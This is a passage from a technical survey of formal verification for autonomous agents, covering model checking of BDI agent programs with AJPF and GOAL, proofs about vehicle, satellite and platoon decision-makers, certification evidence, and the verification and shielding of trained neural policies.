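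The size of the search also depends on the property being checked. For a contract net with three agents and one goal g, checking ◇P(g) needed 106 states, ◇B(ag1, g) needed 152, and one longer formula needed 294. The second check probably needed more states than the first because agent 1 learns that g is true only after it has become true.

To compare AJPF with the earlier translations, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the two garbage robots in Gwendolen. All three checkers verified that at some point robot 1 intends to continue its search and believes that it is searching:

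| Checker | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,070 |
| JPF, earlier translation | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | 3.5 |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours | 0.7 |

AJPF visited one-fourteenth as many states as Spin but took almost 500 times as long. Between two stored states, it has to execute a full reasoning cycle of the interpreter, including matching plans and looking up beliefs, on JPF's slow virtual machine. The Spin translation has already turned the plans into short procedures that work on integers. In the single-agent test, AJPF executed about 96,000 Java instructions for each state it visited, compared with 21,000 for plain JPF. The two Java results are harder to compare because JPF changed between the experiments.

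Much of the checking time came from the random positions of the garbage. When Bordini and colleagues fixed two pieces at known squares, their Java check took 77 seconds instead of nearly 19 hours, and the Spin check took five seconds.

Checks of "eventually" properties also depend on how the agents share the processor. JPF doesn't require every agent to get a turn, so it examines runs in which one agent executes forever and the others never act. Almost any "eventually" property fails on such a run. Dennis and colleagues therefore made agents sleep when they have nothing to do, which lets the others run.

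### The interpreter is part of the proof

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends Gwendolen and AJPF, because AJPF checks the program code that the agent will run, and checks it offline, without slowing the agent down. This removes one gap between the model and the real system. But the same plans can behave differently under different interpreters, and three details matter for the file agent.

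One difference is when the agent checks a plan's context. Suppose the agent is handling several files and executes one step for each in turn. In the AgentSpeak translation, it checks the context only when it selects a plan. If a copy disappears before the agent deletes the original, the agent drops the belief `copied` but still deletes the original. In the AIL, each step of an intention has its own guard, which the agent checks again just before acting. The deletion plan is therefore safe there, unless the copy disappears after the agent last read its sensors.

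Interpreters also differ in how they handle failed actions. Under the AIL's basic rule, execution continues to the next step, so the hasty agent deletes the original even after a failed copy. An alternative rule in the same toolkit records a problem with the goal, which the agent can react to before reaching `delete`.

The order of plans can matter too. Suppose a programmer adds a last resort to the careful agent:

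```
+!done : true <- delete.
```

Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues point out in *CAN-verify* (2023) that Gwendolen selects only the first applicable plan, while the definitions of such languages usually allow any applicable plan. One of the careful agent's original plans always applies, so a Gwendolen agent never uses the new plan, and checking it with AJPF would reveal no fault. An interpreter that can choose any applicable plan could delete the file at once.

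Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their GOAL interpreter implements a variant of the published language and that they have not proved the two equivalent.

### Deductive proof for GOAL programs

In AgentSpeak, a goal is in effect an instruction to run a plan, whereas goals in agent logics describe states to reach. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues argue in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* that this difference was the main reason for the gap between agent logics and agent programs. Their language GOAL has *declarative* goals, which describe states to reach, and a proof theory for programs that use them.

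The state of a GOAL agent is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is its set of beliefs and Γ its set of goals. The program is a list of conditional actions. For the careful file agent:

- if G done and not B copied, do copy
- if G done and B copied, do delete

A function T gives the agent's new beliefs after each action. An action a then changes the agent's state as follows:

⟨Σ, Γ⟩ → ⟨T(a, Σ), Γ without every goal that T(a, Σ) implies⟩

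The agent drops a goal when it believes it has achieved it, which is Rao and Georgeff's blind commitment. The language also has an instruction for dropping goals, so a programmer can write a less strongly committed agent. When an agent adopts a goal, it also adopts any consequence of that goal that it does not yet believe. For example, if it adopts the goal "the original is gone and a copy survives" before it has made a copy, it also adopts the goal "a copy survives".

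The safety rule now has a short proof that doesn't require enumerating states. GOAL permits a conditional action only in a state that satisfies its condition, and the only action that deletes requires the belief B copied. The agent therefore never deletes without that belief, however many attempts it makes.

The proof is about the agent's beliefs, which T determines. T is a function, so it gives one outcome for each action and set of beliefs. If the programmer defines T so that copying always adds the belief `copied`, the proof remains valid, but the agent deletes the original even when the copy has failed. The program needs a separate source of information about whether the copy worked.

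According to *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), a GOAL program is correct if it achieves the agent's goals. This is a liveness property, so any safety rule must be proved separately.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lists three systems that focus on checking BDI programs: an automatic checker for GOAL, one for a language called Brahms, and the framework that contains the AIL and AJPF. Dennis and colleagues cite a comparison of GOAL checkers, which concluded that all agent checkers built on existing model checkers were similarly slow.

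### Environments that change on their own

All these checks depend on an environment that the user supplies. In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2022), Archibald, Calder and colleagues object that the earlier AgentSpeak work covered only some of the environments an agent might meet. They model the environment as a non-deterministic automaton that can change at the start of every reasoning cycle, regardless of what the agent does. An action changes only the environment, and the agent learns the result when it next reads its sensors. They apply this model to the Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN), a language that extends AgentSpeak with declarative goals, parallel tasks and recovery from failed plans.

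Their example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and never fly home. The PRISM model checker showed that the original design can break this rule in two ways. The drone can detect an object while it is still parking, which ends its patrol goal and sends it home at once. The weather can also turn harsh just after a detection, and the plan for returning doesn't check for this. The corrected design doesn't count the patrol as finished while the weather is harsh, and it pauses the return if the weather turns harsh, so the rule holds. The original model had 167 states and took 54 seconds to build, and the corrected one had 282 states and took 129 seconds.

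Another requirement is that the drone always finishes its task, and neither design meets it. There may never be anything to detect, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to leave. As with the file agent's broken disk, only an assumption about the environment can rule out these cases.

The method of Archibald and colleagues covers only the environments that the automaton allows, although they describe it as covering all possible environments. In the drone example, harsh weather clears only after the drone has waited, and the drone perceives everything in the environment. Returning to base is a single action, so the check cannot cover the case where the drone leaves in good weather and meets a storm halfway.

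Xu and colleagues built a tool for CAN programmers who have no training in verification. Users can write simple requirements in a fixed form of English, and the tool checks by default whether a task can fail. One test program had a drone collect dust samples and take photographs at the same time. Syntax checks found nothing wrong, but model checking showed that the mission could fail because the two tasks competed for memory and storage. Doing one after the other solved the problem. State explosion remains a problem. For a robot that cleans and inspects a building, the time to construct the model rose from a few seconds to a few hours as the number of floors increased towards 20. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a tool used at design time.

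### Adding probabilities

A system fails a safety property if any possible run violates it, however unlikely that run is. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* defines probabilistic model checking as calculating how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state.

Suppose one success report in a thousand is wrong, and the careful file agent deletes the original after each report. The formula □¬lost is false, whether the agent handles one file or a million. A probabilistic checker would calculate a 0.1% chance of losing a given file. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one file in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An operator can use these numbers to decide whether it is worth comparing each copy with the original.

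If the program leaves no choices open, it and its environment form a Markov chain, in which every event has a fixed probability. If it leaves some open, they form a Markov decision process, and the checker calculates the highest and lowest probabilities over all ways of making those choices. For example, if the careful agent has the added last resort and success reports are always right, an interpreter that may select any applicable plan can use the last resort immediately, deleting the file, or never use it. The probability of losing the file therefore ranges from 0 to 1. This range would alert the designer to the dangerous plan, which a check with Gwendolen's fixed order would miss.

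Several projects generate such models automatically from agent programs. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) simplifies AgentSpeak so that every program corresponds to a Markov chain or a Markov decision process, and produces the input for PRISM. The agent can also run PRISM during operation to predict the outcome of each option and choose the best. *Generating Safe Autonomous Decision-Making in ROS* (2022) translates GOAL-style specifications into models for PRISM and a similar checker, Storm. An earlier version of this method allowed only one agent with one goal, while the new translation is meant for multiple agents and goals.

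*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) continues this work with a variant of GOAL that can be translated automatically for Storm and for NuSMV, a non-probabilistic model checker. It reports much better performance with Storm than in one of the earlier studies, and notes that previous work had not specifically discussed how to handle agents with many goals. A file agent that treats each of a thousand files as a separate goal has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of remaining goals.

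## Proving what an autonomous vehicle's decision-maker will choose (2011 to 2026)

The file-deletion agent's environment has five states. An agent that drives a car or flies an aircraft has an environment whose states nobody can list in full, because it includes weather, worn parts and other drivers. Since about 2011, researchers based mainly at the University of Liverpool have therefore proved properties of the choices a vehicle's software makes and analysed the effects of those choices separately.

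### Separating decisions from control

*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a layered design that many autonomous systems share. At the top, a rational agent makes the high-level choices, such as where to go and how to respond to a fault. Below it, a control system makes continuous small corrections to speed and direction, and below that are the motors and sensors. On an unmanned aircraft, the agent picks a destination and the autopilot can then fly there. The agent does nothing more unless the destination changes or something goes wrong.

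The agent reasons about facts that are either true or false, but sensors produce streams of numbers. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes satellites in which a separate program translates between the two. The program receives readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3 and, if the pressure drops, gives the agent the belief that a thruster is broken.

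This keeps the number of situations small enough to check. In a later paper, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a vehicle with one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is a path. These beliefs have only four possible combinations. If the path plan has priority, the vehicle fails in one of them, because it drives on when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis reports that wrong priorities when several things happen at once are typical of the errors such checks find.

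The older approach describes the whole system as a *hybrid automaton*, a state machine in which each state has its own equations of motion. Dennis and colleagues object that complicated decisions need very many states. A checker also cannot examine the decisions alone, because the speeds and positions possible in one state depend on those in the previous state. The automaton is also usually a model of the agent's program, while AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, can run the program itself.

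### Asking what the agent believes

An ordinary safety proof establishes □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead propose proving □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They likewise replace the liveness property ◇good with ◇B good.

Taken literally, □B¬bad is stronger than their reading of it, because an agent with no belief either way about whether something bad is happening would violate the formula. The difference rarely matters in AJPF, because its belief operator applies only to simple facts, so the user has to write either ¬B bad or a positive belief such as B safe. Many of the safety properties in these studies connect an action to a belief, as in □(A accelerate → B safe), where A means that the agent performs the action.

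Fisher, Dennis and Webster add a condition on intentions:

B(p → ◇bad) → ¬Intend p

If the agent believes that achieving p will eventually lead to something bad, it must not intend p. This includes foreseen side effects, which a rule against only intended harm would not cover. For example, if the hasty file agent believes that freeing the space will lose the file, it must not intend to free the space.

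They prefer questions about belief for several reasons. No model of the real world is exact, so a proof that a vehicle never crashes depends on assumptions about roads, sensors and other drivers. In a detailed simulation, those assumptions are hidden in the code, where even the modellers may overlook them. We also judge people by their choices. A driver who competently uses all the available information and picks the safest option has behaved safely, even if a hidden fault then causes an accident. The approach also distinguishes accidental from deliberate danger. An agent that misjudged a situation needs better sensors or a better model of the world, while one that knew of the danger and went ahead needs a different program.

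Dennis and colleagues make a proof independent of the world by listing every belief that the translating program can supply and having the model checker try them in every combination. Some combinations make little physical sense, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. A property that holds in every combination holds however the world behaves, provided the list is complete. They compiled the lists by hand, and in the larger examples they had to leave some beliefs out to keep the search manageable.

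### The search-and-rescue robot

The clearest example is a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried after an earthquake. It can detect the person only from the same square. The robot's program, written in Gwendolen, sends it to an unchecked square. If it sees nobody there, it marks the square as empty and moves to another. It repeats this until it sees a person or believes that the whole area is empty. Each time the robot reads its sensors, the model checker tries both possible results.

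AJPF verified that the robot never believes it can leave without a reason:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

It also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a person, then for each of the nine squares it will eventually believe that it is in that square:

□¬B human → (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))

Neither formula mentions where the person is. To conclude that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

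- **Correct sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if the person is in its square.
- **Correct movement:** at every moment, the robot believes it is in a given square if and only if it is there.
- **A stationary person:** the person is in one square of the grid and stays there.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot never believes that it sees a person. Then, for each of the nine squares, it eventually believes that it is in that square. When it believes that it is in the person's square, it is there, because its movement is correct, and the person is there too, because the person has not moved. Since its sensors are correct, the robot must then believe that it sees a person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point the robot does believe that it sees a person and, because its sensors are correct, the person is in its square. An automatic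 theorem prover confirmed the argument for the 3 × 3 grid.

The proof needs all three assumptions. A person who can move might crawl from an unsearched square into one the robot has already checked. The robot would then conclude that the area was empty and leave, and both verified formulas would still be true. The robot must also move reliably, because the program records its new position just before sending the command to move. A robot with a jammed wheel would believe it had visited squares it never reached.

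### Combining proofs about separate robots

Dennis and colleagues then add a second robot, which lifts rubble. They use *assume-guarantee reasoning*: prove that each component keeps a guarantee as long as its inputs meet an assumption, then show that the rest of the system meets that assumption. Writing Bₛ for the searcher's beliefs and Bₗ for the lifter's, the argument has three steps:

- □(Bₛ found → ◇Bₛ sent): if the searcher finds someone, it sends the lifter a message.
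- □(Bₛ sent → ◇Bₗ received): every message arrives.
- □(Bₗ received → ◇Bₗ free): if the lifter receives a message, it eventually believes that the person is free.

Together these imply □(Bₛ found → ◇Bₗ free). AJPF checked the claims about the searcher and the lifter separately, so it never had to explore both robots' behaviour at once. The claim about messages is an assumption about the radio link.

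In this version, the lifter concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble. A more careful lifter would keep working until its sensors showed the area was clear. Analysing the program alone cannot prove that such a lifter ever finishes, because its sensors might never report a clear area. Dennis and colleagues could prove only that once the lifter believes someone is trapped, it eventually intends to free them or believes that they are free. To prove more, they had to assume that lifting eventually clears the rubble.

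### Satellites

The satellite software was a harder test because its programmers had not written it with verification in mind. They had already tested it in simulation, where another program inserted hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. Each satellite has to take a position in a formation and switch fuel lines if one breaks.

AJPF needed 33 states and ten seconds to verify that a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, assuming that no failures are possible, that the control system always produces a route when asked, and that following the route always works. When any of the three thrusters could break, AJPF needed 16,609 states and 79 minutes, and verified only that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster. A separate coordinating program assigns four satellites their places in a formation.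 AJPF needed 3,333 states and 65 minutes to verify that, if the satellites all report back, this program eventually believes they have changed from a square to a line.

Model checking found faults that the tests had missed. The program could not properly handle a report of a broken thruster that arrived after it had abandoned a manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster that broke again. Dennis and colleagues added plans for both cases. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report another fault, in which a satellite that received an order to move while dealing with a broken fuel line could try to go to two places at once.

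### Cruise control

For cruise control, Dennis and colleagues started from an existing proof by Loos and colleagues, who had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to show that cars don't collide if they follow a certain rule. Under this rule, a car may accelerate only if it is a safe distance behind the car in front. Otherwise it must brake, unless it has already stopped.

A distance is safe if the following car would still stop behind the car in front after accelerating as hard as it can for one reaction time and then braking gently, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², gentle braking at 5 m/s² and hard braking at 8 m/s². The following car covers 31 metres while it accelerates and 102 while it brakes, and the car in front covers 56,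 so the gap must be more than about 77 metres.

AJPF verified □(A accelerate → B safe) and a similar formula for changing lanes. If the belief *safe* is always correct, the agent never accelerates when the driving rule forbids it. But the formula covers only half of the rule. An agent that held a steady speed while the gap closed would satisfy the formula and still crash. The program has a plan to brake when the agent stops believing *safe*, but the rule requires it to brake within one reaction time, and AJPF cannot express deadlines.

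Dennis reports a check of a related property. Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must always be true that it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. The check covered 4,906 states and took 32 minutes. The property still sets no deadline, so the car could satisfy it by braking too late.

### Aircraft and road rules

For vehicles that replace a human operator, the existing rules for people are an obvious source of specifications. According to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Webster and colleagues used AJPF to check the agent controlling a pilotless aircraft against the UK's Rules of the Air. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give three of the formulas that the agent passed:

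- □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)): turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on.
- □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)): near an aerodrome, don't turn right unless told to.
- □(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven): taxi only with clearance.

The rules on head-on approaches and on turns near an aerodrome can conflict. If an agent believes that it is changing heading near an aerodrome and that another aircraft is approaching head-on, one formula requires it to believe that it is heading right and the other forbids this. The agent can satisfy both formulas only if it never believes that it is in this situation. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that verification can reveal such inconsistencies in the rules. They formalised only a very small part of the Rules of the Air. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* gives the length of the full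 text as some 15,000 words, parts of which have several interpretations, and describes formalising them all as impractical.

Alves, Dennis and Fisher built UK junction rules into a vehicle agent in 2020 and published a model-checking approach to them in 2021; both papers are cited in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022). In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), Schwammberger and Alves added safe gaps in traffic to a logic of road space. They formalised three of the Highway Code's 14 junction rules and left checking an agent against them for later work. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) writes junction rules in a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. At a stop sign, for example, the vehicle stops and then queries the rules for permission to enter the junction.

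*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that drives a taxi on a grid of squares with fixed obstacles. If the agent cannot avoid a collision, a situation that ordinary traffic rules don't settle, it should hit an obstacle that will do little damage to the taxi rather than one that will do more. AJPF verified this property for one ride and three obstacles, with 25,465 states. A pedestrian would usually damage a car less than a wall would, so on a real street the property could favour hitting the pedestrian.

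### Vehicle platoons

In a platoon, a professional driver controls the lead vehicle and the others follow it automatically, about five metres apart. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) checked the agents that decide when a vehicle may join or leave. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader sends its agreement, the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane. Automatic speed control then takes over, followed by automatic steering when the vehicle is less than 20 metres behind the one in front.

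AJPF took about 12 hours to verify that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes it has received the leader's agreement. This result does not prove that there is a gap, and AJPF could not handle the whole platoon. Kamali and colleagues therefore built a second model by hand, with a leader and three other vehicles, for Uppaal, a model checker for state machines with clocks. In this model, a simple state machine with the same inputs and outputs replaces each agent program. Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify that whenever a vehicle has the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the chosen place has already made room. It also verified that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

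They proved a theorem that justifies combining the two results. For the AJPF check, they removed all timing from the vehicles and the radio link, so a message that arrives within three seconds is modelled as arriving eventually. Removing the timing only adds possible behaviour, so any property of the agent that holds without the timing also holds with it. For the Uppaal check, they assumed that the agents' own computation takes negligible time, so replacing each program with the simpler machine doesn't change when anything happens. Together, the results show that a vehicle never starts to join before there is room for it.

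The theorem requires the simple machines to match the real programs. Kamali and colleagues tested this by describing the machines' behaviour in temporal formulas and checking the agent code against them. They report no fault in the code for joining or leaving the platoon. However, they left out two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe when messages arrive late and one for dissolving it if the delays continue, because AJPF could not verify any property with them included. The verified agent therefore lacks the procedures it would need if the radio link failed.

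*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds properties about the vehicles' positions. It reuses the earlier results for unchanged parts of the system, so only the new parts need checking.

### When the agent's beliefs are false

An agent can pass all these checks and still do harm. Suppose the file-deletion agent copies a file, the disk corrupts the copy, and the copy command reports success. The agent then believes *copied* and deletes the original. The file is lost, even though the agent obeyed □(A delete → B copied) and never believed that anything bad was happening.

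A property about beliefs can favour a worse design. Suppose an engineer adds a step that compares each copy with the original. The agent can now believe that a copy is corrupt, so a bug in its plans could make it delete the original despite that belief, and the check would fail. Removing the comparison would make the program pass, because the agent could then delete the original only without believing that the copy is corrupt.

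Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that checking an agent's choices is only part of the analysis. Someone also has to establish how accurate and reliable its beliefs are. One reply to the objection is that their method states what the proof assumes about those beliefs. For the file agent, the assumption is

□(B copied → a good copy exists)

Together with the verified formula, this assumption implies that the agent deletes the original only when a good copy exists. The corrupt copy makes the assumption false, and readers of the theorem can see that the result depends on the disk.

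The next step is to analyse whatever should make the assumption true, as KeYmaera did for the distance between cars. Dennis describes a general way to combine such results, in which each part of a system has a *contract*. The contract lists the part's inputs, the variables it may change, its assumption and its guarantee. If a part receives an input while its assumption holds, it must eventually produce an output that satisfies its guarantee.

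Dennis applies this to a rescue rover with a route planner and two agents, one that chooses targets and one that carries out routes. The planner's contract guarantees that every route it suggests includes the current target. The target-choosing agent's contract guarantees that it will pick the charging point when the battery is low, and otherwise the place with the strongest heat signal. From these contracts, Dennis and colleagues proved that if every available route is too long for the battery, the rover will eventually have a route that includes the charging point, provided such a route exists. The target-choosing agent's contract covers all positions, but AJPF checked the agent only for particular ones.

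Many of these assumptions are also all-or-nothing, so a single wrong success report means the theorem about the file agent no longer applies. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove statements with probabilities instead. For example, they might prove that if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, there is a 97% chance that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. In 2013 they had only begun to connect AJPF to a probabilistic model checker.

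Another reply is to use a runtime monitor to test the assumptions while the system runs. In the cruise-control example, Dennis assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. These assumptions cut the check from 4,906 states to 1,677, and from 32 minutes to eight. To test the monitor, Dennis and colleagues removed the feature that stopped the driver from accelerating dangerously. The program still passed the check under the assumptions but failed without them. When the driver in a motorway simulation accelerated at an unsafe moment, the monitor reported that an assumption had failed.

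A warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. Dennis suggests logging it, handing control to a human operator or switching to a fail-safe mode, without prescribing one response. For the file agent, the copy has to be compared with the original before the original is deleted.

### Proofs as evidence for certification

Certification is a legal decision by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. The developer may present an *assurance case*, an organised argument that the system is acceptable for its intended use in respects such as safety. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that the safety argument for an aircraft usually assumes that the pilot, given appropriate information, will act to keep it safe. When an agent replaces the pilot, developers can check whether the agent's choices satisfy the same assumption.

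Such a proof supports one claim among several. For the cruise control, an assurance case would need at least these:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cars that follow the driving rule don't collide | KeYmaera proof |
| The agent accelerates only if it believes *safe* | AJPF check of the program |
| The agent brakes within one reaction time when it stops believing *safe* | timing analysis or tests, since AJPF cannot check deadlines |
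| The agent believes *safe* only when the distance is safe | sensor tests before use, monitoring during use |

If any of these claims is false, the cars may collide even though the other three are true.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Michael Fisher and five co-authors, divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The *reactions* layer handles immediate physical control, like an autopilot. The *rules* layer follows explicit regulations, such as the Rules of the Air. The *principles* layer handles unusual situations in which the system may need to break a rule. For example, if a failing drone must either enter a forbidden but uninhabited zone or crash in a populated area, it should tell air traffic control that it will break the rule and then enter the zone. The law may not allow such reasoning. When Fisher and colleagues wrote the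 paper, German drivers could not lawfully exceed the speed limit even to save a life.

Model checking suits the rules layer best because its rules are explicit. Some researchers have also applied it to ethical principles in agent programs, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer.

They suggest deciding what to verify by starting with the licence that a person needs for the same job. Some of its tests are less suitable for software. A written exam shows that a person can reason about the subject, but a program could memorise the answers, so an assessor would have to test it in realistic scenarios or prove properties of it. A licence also takes many abilities for granted. A human pilot would notice if a wing came off, but an agent needs some way to detect this and a plan for what to do next. Regulators would also have to specify how much useful work they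 expect, because an automated air traffic controller can prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft.

Some standards already accepted formal proofs as evidence when this framework appeared in 2020. DO-178C was the main route to approval for software in civil aircraft, and its supplement DO-333 explains how to meet its objectives with formal methods. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends formal methods at all but the lowest level of risk. Railway developers used formal verification mainly for the most critical functions, such as signalling and braking.

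These standards contained little about autonomy, and most were written for human readers to interpret. Fisher and colleagues concluded that certifying large autonomous systems against them was not feasible. Approval processes also tended to rely on the assumption that engineers can identify every hazard in advance and that the list will not change during the system's life. This assumption is hard to defend for a vehicle on public roads, and harder if the vehicle keeps learning, because its behaviour can then change after approval.

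## Verifying policies that were trained rather than written (2017 to 2026)

A vehicle that learns usually has a neural network in place of the plans that earlier agents had. The network is still an agent in the formal sense, a function from histories to actions, but a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, produces that function. The algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until the network's choices earn a high reward. Researchers call the result a *policy*.

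Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe such an agent by a function r. At each step, r takes the latest observation o and a list of numbers h, the network's *hidden state*, and returns an action and a new hidden state:

r(o, h) = (a, h′)

The hidden state holds everything the agent retains of its history. It might consist of 32 numbers, none of them labelled `copied` or *done*. AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, therefore cannot apply its operators for beliefs, goals and intentions to it. For this reason, Hosseini and colleagues write specifications about the environment. "Delete only if you believe a copy exists" becomes "delete only if a copy exists". The new specification is closer to what the file's owner wants, but checking it requires a model of the disk.

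### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the standard model of the environment, a *Markov decision process* (S, s₀, A, P, R):

- S is a finite set of states, and s₀ is the initial one.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s.
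- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for going from s to s′ by action a.

This model adds rewards to the earlier model of an environment and replaces τ's set of possible next states with probabilities. For the file-deletion agent, P(start, copy) might give *copied* a probability of 0.9 and *failed* 0.1. P depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any part of the history that matters.

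The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting can make an unsafe policy optimal even if copying is free and never fails. With *done* worth 10 and *lost* worth 9, as before, deleting at once earns 9. Copying first delays the reward by one step, so it earns 10γ. If γ is 0.8, that is only 8, and the best policy destroys the file.

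Training itself is also dangerous. A large penalty for *lost* can teach the learner to avoid that state, but only after it has lost some files.

### Checking a network together with its environment

Analysing a network alone can show which actions follow from which observations. A proof about runs must cover the whole loop, in which the network's action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. Hosseini and colleagues model the environment as a set of possible next states for each action, without probabilities, so a proof covers every outcome. Several agents can share the environment, each with its own memory and partial view.

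Their method requires every part of the loop to be *piecewise linear*, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces. Networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x), meet this condition, but the physics of a swinging pole does not, so they approximate the physics.

The fastest technique pushes ranges of values through the network. In one of their examples, a small network receives two inputs between 0 and 1 at every step and calculates

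- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + the previous z)

with z starting at 0. The task is to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. Since y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, their difference is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, which isn't good enough. In fact z is always 0. If x₂ is at least x₁, then y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁, and otherwise it equals −(x₁ + x₂), so it is never positive. The ranges miss this because they treat y₁ and y₂ as independent, although both come from the same inputs.

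An exact method keeps the equations. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving 0. A solver for *mixed-integer linear programming* searches the combinations of on and off units for one that violates the specification. With 64 units there are up to 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations over ten steps, so Hosseini and colleagues first calculate the ranges and use them to fix as many units as possible as on or off. In the example, the input to y₂ is never negative, so that unit is always on.

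For a fixed number of steps, this procedure can in principle decide any formula. For runs of unlimited length the problem is undecidable, and the available methods sometimes return "unknown". One way to refute ◇p is to find a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden state without reaching p, and so can repeat forever, like the file agent's run on a dead disk. To prove □p, the checker uses the same induction that proved the careful file agent safe. It looks for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains every starting state, that no step can leave, and in which p always holds.

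Hosseini and colleagues tested networks with one or two recurrent layers, and stopped any check that ran for 10,000 seconds:

| Task | Network | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| balance a pole on a cart | two layers of 16 units | always within limits on angle and position | proved for four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each |
| same | one layer of 32 | same | tightest limit proved in 41 seconds; two looser limits timed out |
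| same | one layer of 16 | same | refuted for all four limits, in 2 to 3 seconds each |
| swing up a pendulum | two layers of 10 | eventually upright | one of four checks finished, in 8,626 seconds |
| land a spacecraft in wind | two layers of 32 | angle within a limit after ten steps | decided in 396 to 553 seconds |

A proof of the tightest angle limit also covers the looser ones, so the timeouts in the second row are failures of the search, not evidence against the policy. For the lander, an older method took more than two hours to check five steps ahead, while the new one took less than a minute.

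They also checked teams of two and four agents that must cover a set of landmarks. Each agent's network had two layers of eight units, and the properties had time bounds of up to nine steps. Checking time grew almost exponentially with the bound. The paper reports that the first agent always reaches a landmark and stays there, but doesn't always keep returning to one. This cannot be right, because staying at a landmark counts as returning to it under the paper's formulas. The two labels were probably swapped.

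These proofs hold only under narrow conditions. The cart starts in the centre with its pole upright, and the result applies to the real equations of motion only if the approximation allows every movement that those equations allow. The printed formula for the pole limits its angle in only one direction, so a pole leaning the other way would satisfy it at any angle. The largest network has 64 recurrent units, which makes it far smaller than a large language model with billions of weights.

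### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They put a *shield* between the agent and its environment, a program that blocks any action after which the agent might be unable to keep a safety property. They calculate it in five steps:

1. Turn the safety property into a state machine that enters an error state when a run violates it.
2. Build a finite model of the environment that allows everything the real environment might do.
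3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses actions. The agent loses if the error state is reached.
4. Find the *winning region*, the states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever. This is the calculation that solved the file agent's maintenance task.
5. In each state, permit exactly those actions that are certain to stay in the winning region.

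Take the rule □¬lost, and give the file agent one more action, *move*, which is available in *start* and *failed*. It erases the original while writing the copy. The agent is then in a new state, *moving*, where it can only continue, and the outcome is *done* or *lost* depending on the disk. The calculation begins with every state except *lost*. The first pass removes *moving*, because continuing may lose the file. The second pass removes nothing, because the agent can still copy in *start* and *failed* and delete in *copied*. The shield is therefore:

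| State | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| start | copy | delete, move |
| failed | copy | delete, move |
| copied | delete | – |

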